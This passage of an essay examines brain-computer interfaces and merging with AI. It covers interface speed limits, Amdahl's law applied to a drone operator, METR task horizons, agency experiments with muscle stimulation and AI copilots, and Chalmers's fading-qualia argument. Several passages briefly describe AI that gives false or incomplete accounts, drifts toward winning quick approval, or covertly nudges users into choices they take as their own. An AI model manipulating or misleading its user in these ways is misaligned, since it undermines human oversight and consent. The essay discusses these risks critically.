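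Jiang also separates what an interface can record, what software can decode from the recording, and what the user can confirm as her own. A speech implant might detect a word that its user considered and rejected, and only she can say whether she meant it. More electrodes would let the software detect more of these half-formed words and intentions, but she would still have to choose among them, no faster than before. Software that predicts her choices would leave her fewer to make, but at some point it would start choosing for her.

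Suppose there is a hidden stream after all, and it runs at 100 bits a second. A perfect implant would let someone express herself 10 times faster, which would be a remarkable invention, but the gain would happen only once. Her brain would then set the limit again, while AI could go on improving.

### Bostrom's objection

Sending information into the brain has a different problem. Bostrom discussed it in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that a commenter quotes below *A visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence*. He pointed out that people already have an excellent way to receive data. The retina transmits nearly 10 million bits a second, by his figure, and the visual cortex is highly adapted to finding meaning in them. (Zheng and Meister's much larger number is for the light-detecting cells, before the retina compresses the signal.)

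Sending more data to the brain would do little to help someone think or learn faster unless the parts of the brain that make sense of data also improved. Those parts make up nearly the whole brain, so upgrading them all would take what Bostrom called a "whole brain prosthesis", which he considered another name for artificial general intelligence. Anyone who had that could run it on a computer outside the body, without surgery.

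The drone operator already receives more video than she can follow, so a second route for the same feeds wouldn't help her. She would benefit from software that watched the feeds and told her that the second vehicle had stopped, but a screen can display that alert.

Bostrom was also sceptical about downloading knowledge from one brain to another. According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, he reasoned that each brain represents concepts in its own way. Jiang makes a similar point about physical skills. A pattern of activity copied from a pianist's brain would have to suit the recipient's hands, muscles and habits of correcting mistakes. Stimulation might speed up practice without replacing it.

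Some of the people who discussed Bostrom's argument on LessWrong thought he had neglected output, which is much slower than input in people and has more room to improve. One suggested that in very fast chess, a brain-computer link that read a player's candidate moves and checked them for blunders within milliseconds could make her several times faster, which seems plausible. Another argued that a hybrid should combine the strengths of human and machine, citing teams of a good chess player and a laptop that had beaten the strongest humans and computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner rarely adds anything, so hybrids may outperform machines in other fields for only a short time too.

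### The human step

A person can slow down a joint system even when she is good at her part of the work. Computer engineers have a simple formula for this, known as Amdahl's law:

speed-up = 1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

Here h is the share of the original time that the human step takes, and s is how many times faster the machine does everything else.

Suppose the operator needs 100 minutes to find a vehicle in recorded video and decide what to do about it. She spends 90 minutes searching and 10 deciding, so h is 0.1. An AI that searches 100 times faster cuts the search to 0.9 minutes and the whole job to 10.9, which is about nine times faster. Even if the search took no time, she would still need 10 minutes to decide, so no machine can make the job more than 10 times faster.

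Halving the human step has a much larger effect. If she decides in five minutes, the job takes 5.9 minutes, which is about 17 times faster than the original. This is the best quantitative argument for a better interface, because once the machine is fast, her decision takes up nearly all the remaining time.

But an implant could shorten only the part of those 10 minutes that she spends communicating. If she thinks for nine minutes and gives instructions for one, an instantaneous link saves one minute, and the speed-up rises from about nine times to about 10 times. To reach 17 times, she would have to think faster too. An AI that could also make the decision, 100 times faster than she does, would finish the entire job in one minute.

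The model assumes that the machine waits while the person thinks, but in practice it could start on the next search or prepare for each answer she might give. It also leaves out ways her work could change. She might decide only the unusual cases, which would make h much smaller, or take on larger jobs instead of finishing the old ones sooner. But a machine that produces more results also gives her more to check, so h could grow.

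The formula's biggest omission is quality. It counts the operator's 10 minutes purely as delay, even if she spends them noticing that the AI has found the wrong vehicle. If her judgement improves the result, the slower system may be better. A 2017 article in The Conversation predicted that people would be useful at first for decisions that depend on context, but warned that there might be less reason to include them as the machines improved. The human step is worth the delay only while the human is better at something, or while people want a human to decide for reasons other than performance.

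### Adding to the brain or replacing it

If the brain is the bottleneck, one response is to add to it. *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids* (Kitamura, 2025) compares BCIs with brain organoids, pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells. Kitamura treats both as add-ons, because the organoid would join an intact brain, and sets replacement aside on the grounds that the skull leaves little room for expansion.

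In Kitamura's model, a computer or an organoid can add to a natural brain's processing capacity, Φ_H, without limit if the engineering is good enough. The two differ because Kitamura assumes that any processing which directly determines whether someone's consent is valid must happen in her own brain. Her brain can exchange information with a computer only as fast as the brain can handle, however powerful the computer is, so her capacity for genuine consent has a ceiling. An organoid counts as part of her brain, so a larger one raises the ceiling, but Kitamura assumes that it also increases the risk to her identity. A hybrid of the two gets some of its power from the computer, so it needs a smaller organoid.

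Kitamura then assumes that AI's ability grows exponentially. Until AI reaches the human level, nobody needs augmentation to keep up. For a while after that, a brain-computer interface (BCI) is enough. Once AI exceeds the highest level of ability that a person with a BCI can authentically consent to, only an organoid or a hybrid can keep up.

The conclusion about BCIs is sound if one accepts the assumption about consent. It resembles the result for the human step, since someone who has to approve everything can't go faster than she can approve it. The conclusion about organoids is much weaker. No experiment has shown that an organoid makes a person more intelligent, and living tissue needs a blood supply and room to grow. More neurons might not help anyway. Zheng and Meister calculate that a single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits a second, as much as a person's entire behaviour,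 so a shortage of neurons is evidently not what makes people slow.

It also isn't obvious why tissue from a laboratory dish should count as the person's own brain while a chip never does. And the hybrid only postpones the problem, because if AI keeps growing, the person's capacity to consent must grow too, and in the model only a larger organoid can increase it.

Replacement, the drone operator's stage 4, could in principle avoid the ceiling, because artificial parts might run faster than neurons and wouldn't all have to fit inside her skull. But Amdahl's law applies inside the head too, so replacing one region would achieve little if the others stayed slow. By the time surgeons had replaced enough to make her think thousands of times faster, they would have built something close to Bostrom's whole brain prosthesis, and it could keep pace with AI because it would itself be an AI. The bci/acc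 slides end with the same result, a "pure silicon stack".

### Which would arrive first?

Kitamura acknowledges that the model leaves out how quickly augmentation develops. That speed may matter more than any ceiling, because an implant that arrives 20 years after superintelligence can't help anyone prepare for it.

METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, at one hour, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, at more than five. A later correction lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't give reliable measurements beyond that. By recent estimates,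 the length of task that models can complete doubles in around four months or less.

Implants have improved much more slowly than AI. Even if Neuralink's claim of about 10 bits a second is correct, the record speed for cursor control has doubled only about every six years since the Stanford trial of 2017. Decoded speech is no faster than in 2023.

The two trends measure different things. METR's tasks are mostly software work, which suits AI, and a model that fails half the time is of little use where mistakes are serious. Still, the gap between months and years is too wide for these differences to explain. It exists because a developer can put a new model into service overnight, while a new implant needs surgeons, volunteers and years of waiting to see whether the electrodes last. AI might help engineers design better decoders, but it can't shorten the years of follow-up needed to collect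 long-term safety data.

Once the operator has an implant, her employer could connect it to each new AI model without further surgery. This would help her, but an AI working without her would get the same upgrade.

If current trends continue, AI will probably overtake unaided people at most intellectual work before any implant makes healthy people better at it. A long halt to AI development, such as the one Yudkowsky and Soares want, could allow such implants to come first.

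### Steering instead of keeping up

Supporters of merging can reply that people don't need to match AI, because they only have to decide what it should do. A ship's captain likewise decides where the ship goes without being as strong as its engine.

The numbers partly support this reply. At 10 bits a second, someone working for eight hours without a break would produce 288,000 bits, the equivalent of 57,600 typed words, and few people need that many to say what they want. But if 10 bits a second is enough for steering, a keyboard or a microphone is enough too, so the case for an implant has to rest on something other than speed.

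Steering an AI mostly requires understanding. The operator would need to know the likely consequences of each option for the things she cares about, and how uncertain the forecast was. She wouldn't need to know how the AI had arrived at a plan, just as patients choose operations that they couldn't perform. She would also need a way to discover whether the AI's account was false or left out something important, and the ability to stop the AI while stopping it could still make a difference.

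"Follow the second vehicle" meets this standard because the operator can picture the result and check it on the video. A month-long plan for 500 aircraft, intended to make an enemy withdraw, probably doesn't, even if she agrees with the AI's one-sentence summary. A patient in doubt can ask another surgeon, but if the operator asked another AI, she would need a reason to trust that one too. The Conversation's article describes the same difficulty in asking people to check whether a machine's decisions are ethical when the machine draws on more data than any brain can comprehend.

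The operator's implant also has to ask for her input at the right moments. Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, proposes that an AI-assisted BCI should adjust its pace to the strength of the brain signal, the stakes, and the user's fatigue and goals. It would then act alone, ask for confirmation or return control. The operator's implant might make a small turn at once but ask before flying over a crowded street. This is a framework rather than a tested device, and each question would slow the operator down. An employer whose rivals have faster drones would be tempted to remove the questions.

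Nagarajan also warns that a BCI could become too good at winning quick acceptance while drifting from what its user wants in the long run. The drift may be even harder to spot if the device can also write to the brain. *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (2025) describes how people might explain choices as their own when an AI had nudged them into making them. The user could then give clear commands and see the AI obey every one, without knowing that some had originated with the AI.

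## Who is acting when a machine shares control of the body or brain?

If some of the drone operator's commands could come from an AI, it matters what makes a command hers. Causing an action, feeling that one caused it, and being responsible for it are three different things.

Feeling that you did something, causing it, and being responsible for it usually go together, but one can be present without another, even in people with no implant. Someone who presses the "close doors" button in a lift may feel that she has closed the doors even if the button isn't connected to anything. Someone who knocks over a glass with her elbow causes a spill without feeling that she did anything. A mechanic who skips a brake check can be responsible for a crash that happens while he is at home.

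Shared control, in which a person and a machine each determine part of one action, makes such cases much more common. In a brain-computer interface (BCI), shared control combines the decoder's output with information from sensors. *A Comprehensive Review of Endogenous EEG-Based BCIs for Dynamic Device Control* describes arrangements ranging from systems that only pass the sensor information on to the user to systems that act semi-autonomously. A wheelchair that stops before it hits a wall overrides its user's command, though few users would object.

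### How do researchers measure the feeling?

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency, the feeling of causing an action, is to ask people about it. Researchers might have them rate each movement from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it"). But people tend to overstate their own part. Nagai and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding*, cite evidence that healthy people sometimes claim as their own results very different from what they actually did, and that they take credit more readily when things go well. People using a device that usually helps them would therefore tend to take too much credit for what it does.

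Another method avoids the question by using "intentional binding", an effect that makes a voluntary act and its result seem closer together in time than they were. The participant watches a clock hand that goes round once every 2.56 seconds, presses a switch whenever she likes, and hears a tone 250 milliseconds later. She then reports where the hand was when she pressed the switch, or when she heard the tone. Researchers compare her answers with those she gives when the press or the tone occurs alone.

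Nagai and colleagues tested 48 people this way. On some trials, electrical stimulation of the forearm made the finger press the switch. When people pressed it themselves, the press seemed 36 milliseconds later than it otherwise would and the tone 86 milliseconds earlier, so the interval between them seemed about half its real length. When the stimulation moved the finger, the perceived time of the press hardly changed. But the tone still seemed earlier, even on trials when people felt only a tingle and no finger moved. Only the shift in the perceived time of the press therefore distinguished voluntary movements from stimulated ones. That shift is an average over many trials, so it can't show who made a particular movement.

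Binding also doesn't always match what people report, and some experiments have found it for a machine's actions. Nagai and colleagues treat binding and self-reports as complementary because each captures only part of the experience. Neither measures who caused the action or who is responsible for it.

### When the hand does the opposite

A brain implant lets researchers separate a person's command to move from the movement itself, which is normally impossible. In *Sense of Agency for intracortical brain machine interfaces*, Serino, Bockbrader and colleagues (2022) worked with a man left tetraplegic by a spinal cord injury, who had two years' practice with a 96-channel implant in the hand area of his motor cortex. When he tried to open or close his hand, or bend or straighten his thumb, a decoder identified the intended movement and electrodes on his forearm made his muscles perform it.

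On half the trials, the researchers had the system do the opposite of what he intended, so that his hand closed when he tried to open it. After each trial he said whether he had felt in control and how confident he was. In one experiment he saw the result on a virtual arm that covered his own, and in another he felt his real hand move without seeing it. When the movement matched his command, he reported control on 93.8 per cent of trials with the virtual arm and 97.5 per cent with his real hand. When the movement was the opposite of his command, the figures fell to 5.2 and 8.8 per cent.

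This is reassuring up to a point. He rarely claimed as his own movements that went against his command, and he still felt in control even with a computer and an electric current between his intention and his hand.

In a third experiment, his hidden hand and the virtual hand moved differently. When his real hand did the opposite of what he wanted, seeing the virtual hand move correctly was still enough for him to report control on 52.2 per cent of trials. When only his real hand moved correctly, he reported control on 68.9 per cent. He was less confident in both cases. The drone operator has only the image on her screen, so if it showed the turn she expected while the aircraft made a different one, she would have no sensation in her muscles to alert her.

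Before the movement, recordings from his motor cortex reflected what he intended. Soon after the stimulation began, they more closely matched the movement the machine had made. Someone who examined the recordings later, without precise timings, might conclude that he had intended whatever his body was made to do. This change in activity occurred when he felt the movement but not when he only saw it, so it matters more for a soldier whose limbs a machine moves than for a drone operator.

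Once Serino and colleagues had allowed for the effects of the feedback, the brain signals explained at most about 3 per cent of the variation in the user's ratings of how much he felt in control. An implant therefore probably couldn't rely on these signals alone to detect whether its user felt in control. All these results come from one very experienced user, and Serino and colleagues warn that some may be peculiar to him.

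EPFL's *Pre-movement alpha oscillations in motor cortex shape sense of agency* (2025) links the feeling of control to rhythms in the motor cortex before a movement starts. If those rhythms do influence the feeling, a device that altered them might strengthen it without giving its user any more control.

### Moving someone's finger before she does

Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019), in *Preemptive Action*, asked how much a machine could speed up people's reactions before they stopped feeling like their own. Twelve people tapped a target on a touchscreen as soon as it appeared, which normally took them about a quarter of a second. Electrodes on the forearm could make the ring finger tap first. The pulse came at a random moment from 200 milliseconds before the target appeared to 400 milliseconds after, and people rated each tap from 1 to 7.

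When the pulse coincided with the target, the taps were extremely fast, but the average rating was only 1.25. When it came about 300 milliseconds after the target, the average was 6.81, but people were no faster than usual. Kasahara and colleagues fitted a curve to the ratings in between. With g as the number of milliseconds gained on the person's normal reaction time, it is:

A = 1/(1 + e^(k(g − t₀)))

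Here A is the sense of agency, from 0 for none to 1 for full. The constant k (0.017) determines how steeply agency falls, and t₀ (77.6 milliseconds) is the gain at which agency is one half. The formula gives an agency of about 0.79 for no gain, 0.49 for a gain of 80 milliseconds and 0.2 for a gain of 160. Kasahara and colleagues chose 80 milliseconds as the best balance, but that is a considerable loss of agency, since it puts people halfway between "I did it" and "I did not do it".

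A second experiment, with 12 new people, helps to explain the ratings. On most trials the pulse came 160 milliseconds after the target, which should have produced the 80-millisecond gain. People tried to tap on some of these trials and relaxed and let the machine do it on others. Their fingers tapped about equally fast either way, so the stimulation was driving the movement in both cases. But the average rating was only 1.1 when they relaxed and much higher when they tried to tap. One participant in the first experiment said that when he gave a 7 he hadn't noticed the stimulation moving him. Nagai and colleagues later found a timing that sped up a press while preserving intentional binding, so the evidence for the effect doesn't come entirely from ratings.

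People can therefore feel that they made a movement that a machine started, as long as they were already about to make it themselves. They were wrong about what had moved the finger at that instant, but right that they had decided to tap, and they would have tapped slightly later without the pulse. It seems fair to call the tap their own action, even though the machine determined its timing.

That task, however, involved no decision, so the machine couldn't misjudge what anyone wanted. Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Myo Action*, added a decision. Twelve people had to tap when a green light came on and keep still when a red one did. Stimulation at a fixed time made the finger tap at the red light as well. People could rarely resist, and on the red trials they rated their control at 1.5 out of 7.

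Tanaka and colleagues compared this fixed timing with a device that waited for electrical activity in the person's own muscle before stimulating it. That activity begins shortly before the finger moves, and the device could still save time because a stimulated muscle contracts faster than a voluntary one. People using this device rated their control at 6.1 on red trials and 5.3 on green trials, compared with 3.5 on green trials with the fixed timing.

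The ability to hold back came with a smaller gain in speed. In a simple test without red lights, the device that waited made people about 23 milliseconds faster, while Kasahara and colleagues aimed for 80. The comparison is rough because the equipment and tasks differed, but an employer who cares only about speed would notice the difference. Losing control also changed how some people behaved. One participant using the fixed timing told Tanaka and colleagues, "I just stopped paying attention." That habit would be dangerous in someone whose job is to catch the machine's mistakes.

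### An AI copilot for a paralysed man

A person can have more control over the result of a movement when a machine controls more of the movement itself. Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, tested this with four people wearing EEG caps. Three had no impairment and one was paralysed from the waist down. He gave commands by trying to move his legs, and a decoder turned the EEG signals into movements of a cursor or a robotic arm. An AI copilot inferred his intended target and helped him reach it.

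According to the study's abstract, quoted by Special Education Today, the copilot raised the paralysed man's rate of hitting targets with the cursor by a factor of 3.9. He also used the robotic arm to move four blocks to chosen places on a table. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) reports that this took him about six and a half minutes, and that he couldn't do it without the copilot.

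He looks less reliable in the supplementary results. In a test with a single block, he succeeded in none of 32 attempts alone and in 10 of 32 with the copilot. Mistakes mattered less in the longer task because he could correct them as he went. With the copilot, two of the unimpaired participants improved from 10 and 12 successes out of 32 to 25 and 30. Lee and colleagues had also tried the system for a day with two other paralysed volunteers, whose attempted leg movements did not produce clear enough signals. The copilot might not help them, at least when they use those movements as commands.

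The man steered the arm towards a block, but a camera located it and the arm picked it up automatically after coming within 2.54 centimetres of it. He had less control over the details of the movement but much more over whether the block arrived, which is usually what people want to control. A person eating dinner cares whether the food reaches her mouth and rarely thinks about the angle of her wrist.

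But the result was his only if the copilot guessed correctly which block he wanted. An early version, which took into account the direction he was trying to move, once picked up the wrong block. The mistake did little harm, because there were only four blocks on the table and plenty of time to correct it. If the drone operator's copilot had to guess which of several vehicles she meant, its guess could be the most important part of the decision.

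The success rates also don't measure whether the man felt that he was moving the blocks himself. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites earlier work in which users preferred more control even though a highly autonomous system could outperform them. Someone who has lost most of the use of her body may reasonably prefer to do a task herself, even if the machine would do it much better.

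### A novice with an expert's hands

The muscle-control case in *Cyborg Soldier 2050* is a much more ambitious version of the finger experiments. Implanted optical threads would move a novice soldier's limbs like a professional's. Emanuel and colleagues imagined a central controller that would also receive data from external sensors, such as inserts in his boots, and could move him automatically to avoid a hazard.

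Suppose someone has never stitched a wound, and a controller guides their hands through it perfectly. The skill is in the controller, not the person. This could be checked by switching the controller off and giving the person another patient. A skilled person can also adapt when a wound bleeds unexpectedly, but here the controller would have to detect the bleeding and adjust. The controller's skill ultimately comes from the experts whose movements the engineers copied.

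Some of the skill might become his with practice. Kasahara, Takada and colleagues (2021), in *Preserving Agency During Electrical Muscle Stimulation Training Speeds up Reaction Time*, found that people who had trained with stimulation that preserved their sense of agency reacted 8.1 milliseconds faster immediately after the device came off. The gain is tiny, and the task was very simple compared with surgery, but the result suggests that the body can learn something from a movement led by a machine, much as a tennis pupil learns from a coach who guides their arm through a stroke.

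Whether an act is a person's own depends less on his skill than on whether he decided to do it and can stop it. Suppose a novice uses a controller that moves his body to treat a patient's wound. If he decides to treat the wound, starts the controller and can stop it, then he is treating the patient, even though the skill comes from the controller. In the same way, a driver who would be lost without a satnav still drives to the hospital. But if the controller jerks the novice away from a falling beam before he has seen it, the movement is something that happens to him, like a shove from a friend.

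A controller that fired his rifle would be much more troubling. If a program moved his finger to pull the trigger without his decision, he would physically cause the death, but he wouldn't have killed anyone in the sense that matters for blame. He could still be responsible for wearing the system if he freely agreed to it, knowing that it could fire without him. He would have accepted the risk, like a driver who takes a sleeping pill before setting off.

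How the soldier feels about the shot is a poor guide to any of this. Kasahara and colleagues mention an earlier device that stimulated people's muscles to make them handle objects properly, for example by shaking a spray can before use. Users attributed the shaking to the can. That is harmless with spray paint, but an army should worry if a soldier attributes a shot to his rifle in the same way.

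Letting a novice stop the controller would help less than it seems, because the people who would gain most from its skill are the least able to supervise it. A surgeon can see that a stitch is going in the wrong place, but a novice can't, so he might stop the controller when it was right and let it continue when it was wrong.

### From limbs to thoughts

A person can see when a machine moves her hand. A change the machine makes to her mood or attention is harder to notice, because she has to detect it with the same mind that the machine has changed.

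In *When the Military Brain Merges with an AI-Neural Interface*, security studies professor Łukasz Kamienski considers brain implants that combine AI with closed-loop stimulation. He mentions patients who felt estranged from themselves under deep-brain stimulation, a treatment in which implanted electrodes send pulses to areas deep in the brain. Some reported feeling "like a machine" or an "electric doll", as if their actions were no longer truly their own. Kamienski doesn't say how common these reports are. They show that alienation can happen, but not that a soldier with an attention implant should expect it.

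Kamienski sets out three accounts of autonomy. On the traditional one, someone is autonomous when she acts intentionally, understands what she is doing, and is free from undue control. He thinks the implants may leave intention intact, because they can't give users motives or goals. But users may not understand why they decide as they do, and the implants may narrow their options without their knowledge. He compares this to autocorrect, which sometimes changes the meaning of a message before the writer notices.

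His claim about motives may understate the implants' influence. A device that reduced a soldier's fear could change what she was willing to do without giving her a new goal. She might volunteer for a mission she would otherwise have refused, and sincerely attribute her choice to courage.

On the experiential account, autonomy depends on whether a person feels that she starts, controls and owns what she does. The estranged patients lack autonomy in this sense, even if they chose the treatment, understand it and would choose it again. Some of the people in the finger experiments had the opposite problem, feeling fully in control of taps that the stimulation had started. The experiential account identifies a real form of suffering, but it is incomplete, because people can lack this feeling when their choices are their own and have it when a machine has acted first.

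On the relational account, autonomy depends on a person's dealings with others, and Kamienski extends this to dealings with intelligent machines. He asks whether the soldier, the commander, the manufacturer or the AI should answer for a wrongful act if an implant contributed to it by misreading the soldier's brain. The account also points to a practical safeguard, since colleagues may notice that someone has become reckless or strangely calm before she does.

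#### Adopting the machine's answer

People can hand over their thinking without an implant. Kamienski cites experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave in which participants followed incorrect AI advice nearly 80 per cent of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. Shaw and Nave add AI as a third system, outside the head, that can override both.

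The experiments tested ordinary use of AI, not implants. When an answer appears on a screen, the reader can see where it came from, reread it, compare it with another and find out later that it was wrong. If an implant sends a pulse that shifts the user's attention, there is nothing to reread. That could make surrender to an implant worse, but the experiments can't show this, and an implant that only kept someone alert might even make them more likely to check an AI's answers.

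Cognitive surrender also differs from the finger experiments. A person who copies a wrong answer causes the mistake herself, and nothing prevented her from thinking. She is responsible for not checking the answer if she had the time and knowledge to do so, but less to blame if her employer gave her only three seconds.

Kamienski's deeper worry is that implants will change how people reason. AI finds patterns in past data, whereas a soldier often has to make sense of something that fits no earlier pattern. This is a good objection to an implant that steers decisions towards whatever usually worked, but a much weaker one to an implant that just keeps a soldier awake, because being awake doesn't favour any particular conclusion.

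### Coffee, drill and the alternative

The obvious reply is that people have never had full control over their own minds. Drugs, habits and training constantly shape their decisions, often without their noticing. Armies drill soldiers to take cover before they have thought about it, and people still regard taking cover as the soldier's own act. Nobody would have autonomy if it required understanding every influence on a decision.

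Kamienski answers that people usually feel the effects of caffeine and other stimulants, whereas a closed-loop implant works below awareness. This is a difference of degree, since someone who snaps at a colleague after too much coffee may blame the colleague rather than the coffee. An implant could also be made more noticeable than coffee, for example by sounding a tone whenever it stimulates.

The more important difference is who can change the influence, and when. Drill takes months, so a recruit has time to notice what it is doing to her and perhaps to leave. Afterwards the habit stays with her, and her commander can't adjust it by radio during a mission. But someone whose interests differ from hers could change an implant's software overnight. The comparison with drugs and training shows that hidden influence alone doesn't make an action someone else's, but it doesn't justify secret or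 remote adjustment, which people would object to in a drug as well.

An implant can also restore agency. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* describes a paralysed monkey that walked again in 2016, when a device translated activity in its cortex into stimulation of the nerves to its leg. Without the device, the monkey's wish to walk had no effect on its leg. Machine learning decoded the signals, but the monkey's own brain activity set the leg in motion.

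The same is true of the man with the copilot. Carle Illinois College of Medicine's *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* (2025) quotes Lee's hope that such systems could let people do daily tasks that now require constant help from carers. A carer who moves a cup for someone also interprets what he wants and grasps the cup. A copilot may leave him more in charge than a carer does, even if it makes many of the small choices.

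This reply is convincing for people who have lost an ability, but it doesn't apply to the drone operator. Her hands and attention already work normally, so a machine that takes over part of the job takes away control she already had. That might still be worthwhile if the results are better, but her employer can't justify it as restoring her control.

### When is the action hers?

When a person and a machine share control of an action, the action is the person's own to the extent that she could foresee what the machine would do, could have stopped it, and, on reflection, would endorse what it did.

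To foresee what a system will do, its user needs to know what kinds of action it takes, how often it makes mistakes and what happens when it does. She doesn't need to predict every detail, which nobody can do even for their own muscles. The man with the copilot could know that the arm would pick up a nearby block and might choose the wrong one, but someone whose implant had been secretly updated couldn't know what it would do next.

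Her veto is real only if she has time to use it and understands what she would be stopping. The people whose fingers tapped at the red light didn't have the time, and the novice surgeon doesn't have the understanding. For very fast actions, the machine can wait for a sign of her own decision, as the device of Tanaka and colleagues did. If no such sign is available, she can decide in advance which actions the machine may take alone, though she can then veto only the policy and not each action.

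A person endorses an action if, once she knows what the machine contributed, she accepts acting that way as her own. She can do so without being pleased with the result, since people often make bad decisions that are still their own. If it is safe, she should judge this with the device switched off, because an implant that calms her could also make her less worried about having it. This test is still imperfect because her standards may have changed after years of use, so the opinion of people who knew her before would also help.

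The feeling of control isn't one of the conditions, because people can feel in control when they aren't, or feel they lack control when they have it. But the feeling still matters, because some people who lost it in the finger experiments stopped trying, and someone who has stopped trying can no longer exercise a veto.

A person's responsibility for an action depends mainly on whether she could foresee it and veto it. People are often responsible for actions they later refuse to endorse, which is why they apologise. When someone couldn't foresee or veto an action through no fault of her own, more of the responsibility falls on whoever built the system, configured it or ordered her to use it. Sharing blame among several people doesn't necessarily reduce how much each deserves, though Kamienski fears that accountability may diffuse when so many parties are involved. A manufacturer can be fully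 to blame for hiding a fault, while a commander is also fully to blame for ignoring the warnings. How courts would assign liability is a separate question.

The drone operator at stage 1, who gets suggestions through a headset, can meet all three conditions. She knows roughly what the AI does, she can ignore it, and she steers by hand. Her veto is the weak point because it depends on her having time to think. Her employer could test it by including a few wrong suggestions in training and counting how many she catches. If she catches hardly any, her approval means little, and an employer who keeps her in the job anyway may mainly want someone to blame.

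At stage 2, where an implant reads her commands, a turn she intended is as much hers as one she made with a joystick. If the decoder misreads her, the wrong turn isn't her act, though she may share responsibility for using a decoder with a known error rate over a crowded street. When a copilot guesses which vehicle she means, the choice is hers if she can see the guess and reject it before anything irreversible happens. If the copilot acts immediately and shows her a picture that fits what she expected, she may feel that she made the choice when she didn't.

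It is harder to say who is acting in Stage 3, where an implant restores her attention when it drifts. Kamienski reports that the US Air Force has already worked with the company Neurable on headphones that track attention by EEG, without surgery. An implant that also stimulated her brain would act without a command, so she couldn't veto each pulse. She could still know in advance what it was for, switch it off, and review a record of its pulses after her shift. If it only kept her awake, and she was content with that record on her days off, the decisions she made while alert would be her own.

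The case would be different if the implant raised her attention to some vehicles and let it fade for others. She would still weigh what she saw and give the order, which would probably feel like any other. But the implant would have determined which vehicles she considered, and she couldn't veto ignoring a vehicle she never noticed. The people who decided what the implant should favour would then be mostly responsible for what she missed, unless she knew about the bias and kept using the implant.

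## Would a brain stay conscious as its parts were replaced?

Suppose the drone operator has been through stage 4, and artificial parts now do the work of some of her brain tissue. She flies as well as before, recognises her friends and says she feels fine. But the new parts might produce her behaviour without producing any experience, and nobody else could detect that loss.

A creature is conscious if being that creature feels like something. Being a stone presumably feels like nothing. Philosophers use the word "qualia" for the felt qualities of experiences such as seeing red or having a headache. Whether the woman who wakes up after the operation is conscious is a separate question from whether she is the same person.

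Since the operation is still hypothetical, philosophers have had to rely mostly on thought experiments.

### One neuron at a time

The best-known thought experiment involves replacing the brain gradually. Zenon Pylyshyn discussed a version in 1980, and the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher John Searle later discussed others. In the version the philosopher David Chalmers gives in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), surgeons first replace a single neuron with a silicon chip that takes in the same electrical and chemical signals and sends out the same signals in response. Then they replace the neuron next to it. The two chips can now communicate digitally, so the chemistry between them is no longer needed. The surgeons continue until no neurons are left. Since every chip responds exactly as its neuron would have, the person behaves normally throughout.

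Chalmers argues that she would also stay conscious, with exactly the same experiences, because of a general principle he calls "organizational invariance". A system's functional organization consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and how those states depend on earlier states and on outside inputs. According to the principle, if another system shares a conscious system's organization in enough detail to determine how they would behave, both have the same experiences, whatever they are made of.

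Chalmers accepts that an unconscious silicon copy of a person is conceivable, but argues that it is very unlikely to be possible under the actual laws of nature, because anyone who thinks it is possible has to accept something very strange about people whose brains have been partly replaced.

### Fading qualia

The first argument starts by assuming the opposite of what Chalmers believes:

1. Someone with an ordinary brain is watching a basketball game and sees bright red and yellow uniforms. Her all-silicon copy behaves in the same way but experiences nothing.
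2. Somewhere between the two, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.
3. If it vanishes suddenly, replacing a single neuron can switch off a whole field of experience. No known fundamental law of nature has a jump like that.
4. If it fades, someone halfway along sees only a tepid pink. But she still says that the uniforms are bright red, and sincerely believes it, because her chips do everything that her neurons did.
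5. A conscious, rational person would then be wrong about almost everything she was experiencing, which is very hard to believe.
6. So the assumption is probably false, and the all-silicon copy is conscious too.

The crucial premise, in step 5, is that conscious people whose thinking works normally are generally right about their own experience. Some people who have gone blind insist that they can see, but Chalmers replies that their reasoning is impaired, while the half-silicon person's is not.

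Mogensen (2025) reports in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the philosopher Ned Block disputes this reply. If someone sees pink and sincerely reports bright red, her ability to observe her own experience has failed badly. Chalmers says nothing is wrong with her because she functions just like a healthy person, but that assumes only function matters, which is the point in dispute. The evidence that healthy people judge their experience well also comes entirely from people with neurons, so it is a weak guide to people with chips.

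In Searle's version of the operation, the patient realises that she is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears her own voice calmly say that it sees a red object. Chalmers has a good answer to this. Her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the chips, so no part of her brain could be producing the panic. Searle would have to say that the chips are producing it, which he would hardly want to do.

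Mogensen tries to avoid both sudden loss and fading. Suppose an experience is a pattern of activity across a whole brain, and surgeons gradually replace the brain with silicon. Mogensen compares this to gradually replacing the bronze in a statue of Aristotle with gold. At some point it becomes unclear whether the statue is still a bronze of Aristotle, but it never becomes a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, it might become unclear whether the half-silicon person is having her original experience, but she would never have a duller one, so she would never be wrong about how bright the uniforms looked.

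Mogensen's reply depends on two controversial assumptions. The first is that there can be borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. The second is that no part of the brain's pattern is conscious on its own. Without the second assumption, surgeons could replace only the neurons for vision, and the patient would go blind without noticing while the rest of her experience continued. The reply weakens the argument, but the patient still ends up with no experience at all.

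### Dancing qualia

Chalmers has a second argument because the first, even if it works, leaves open the possibility that the silicon copy has different experiences, such as seeing blue where the original person sees red. People with partly replaced brains might see shades of purple, and none of them would be badly wrong about how vivid or varied their experience was.

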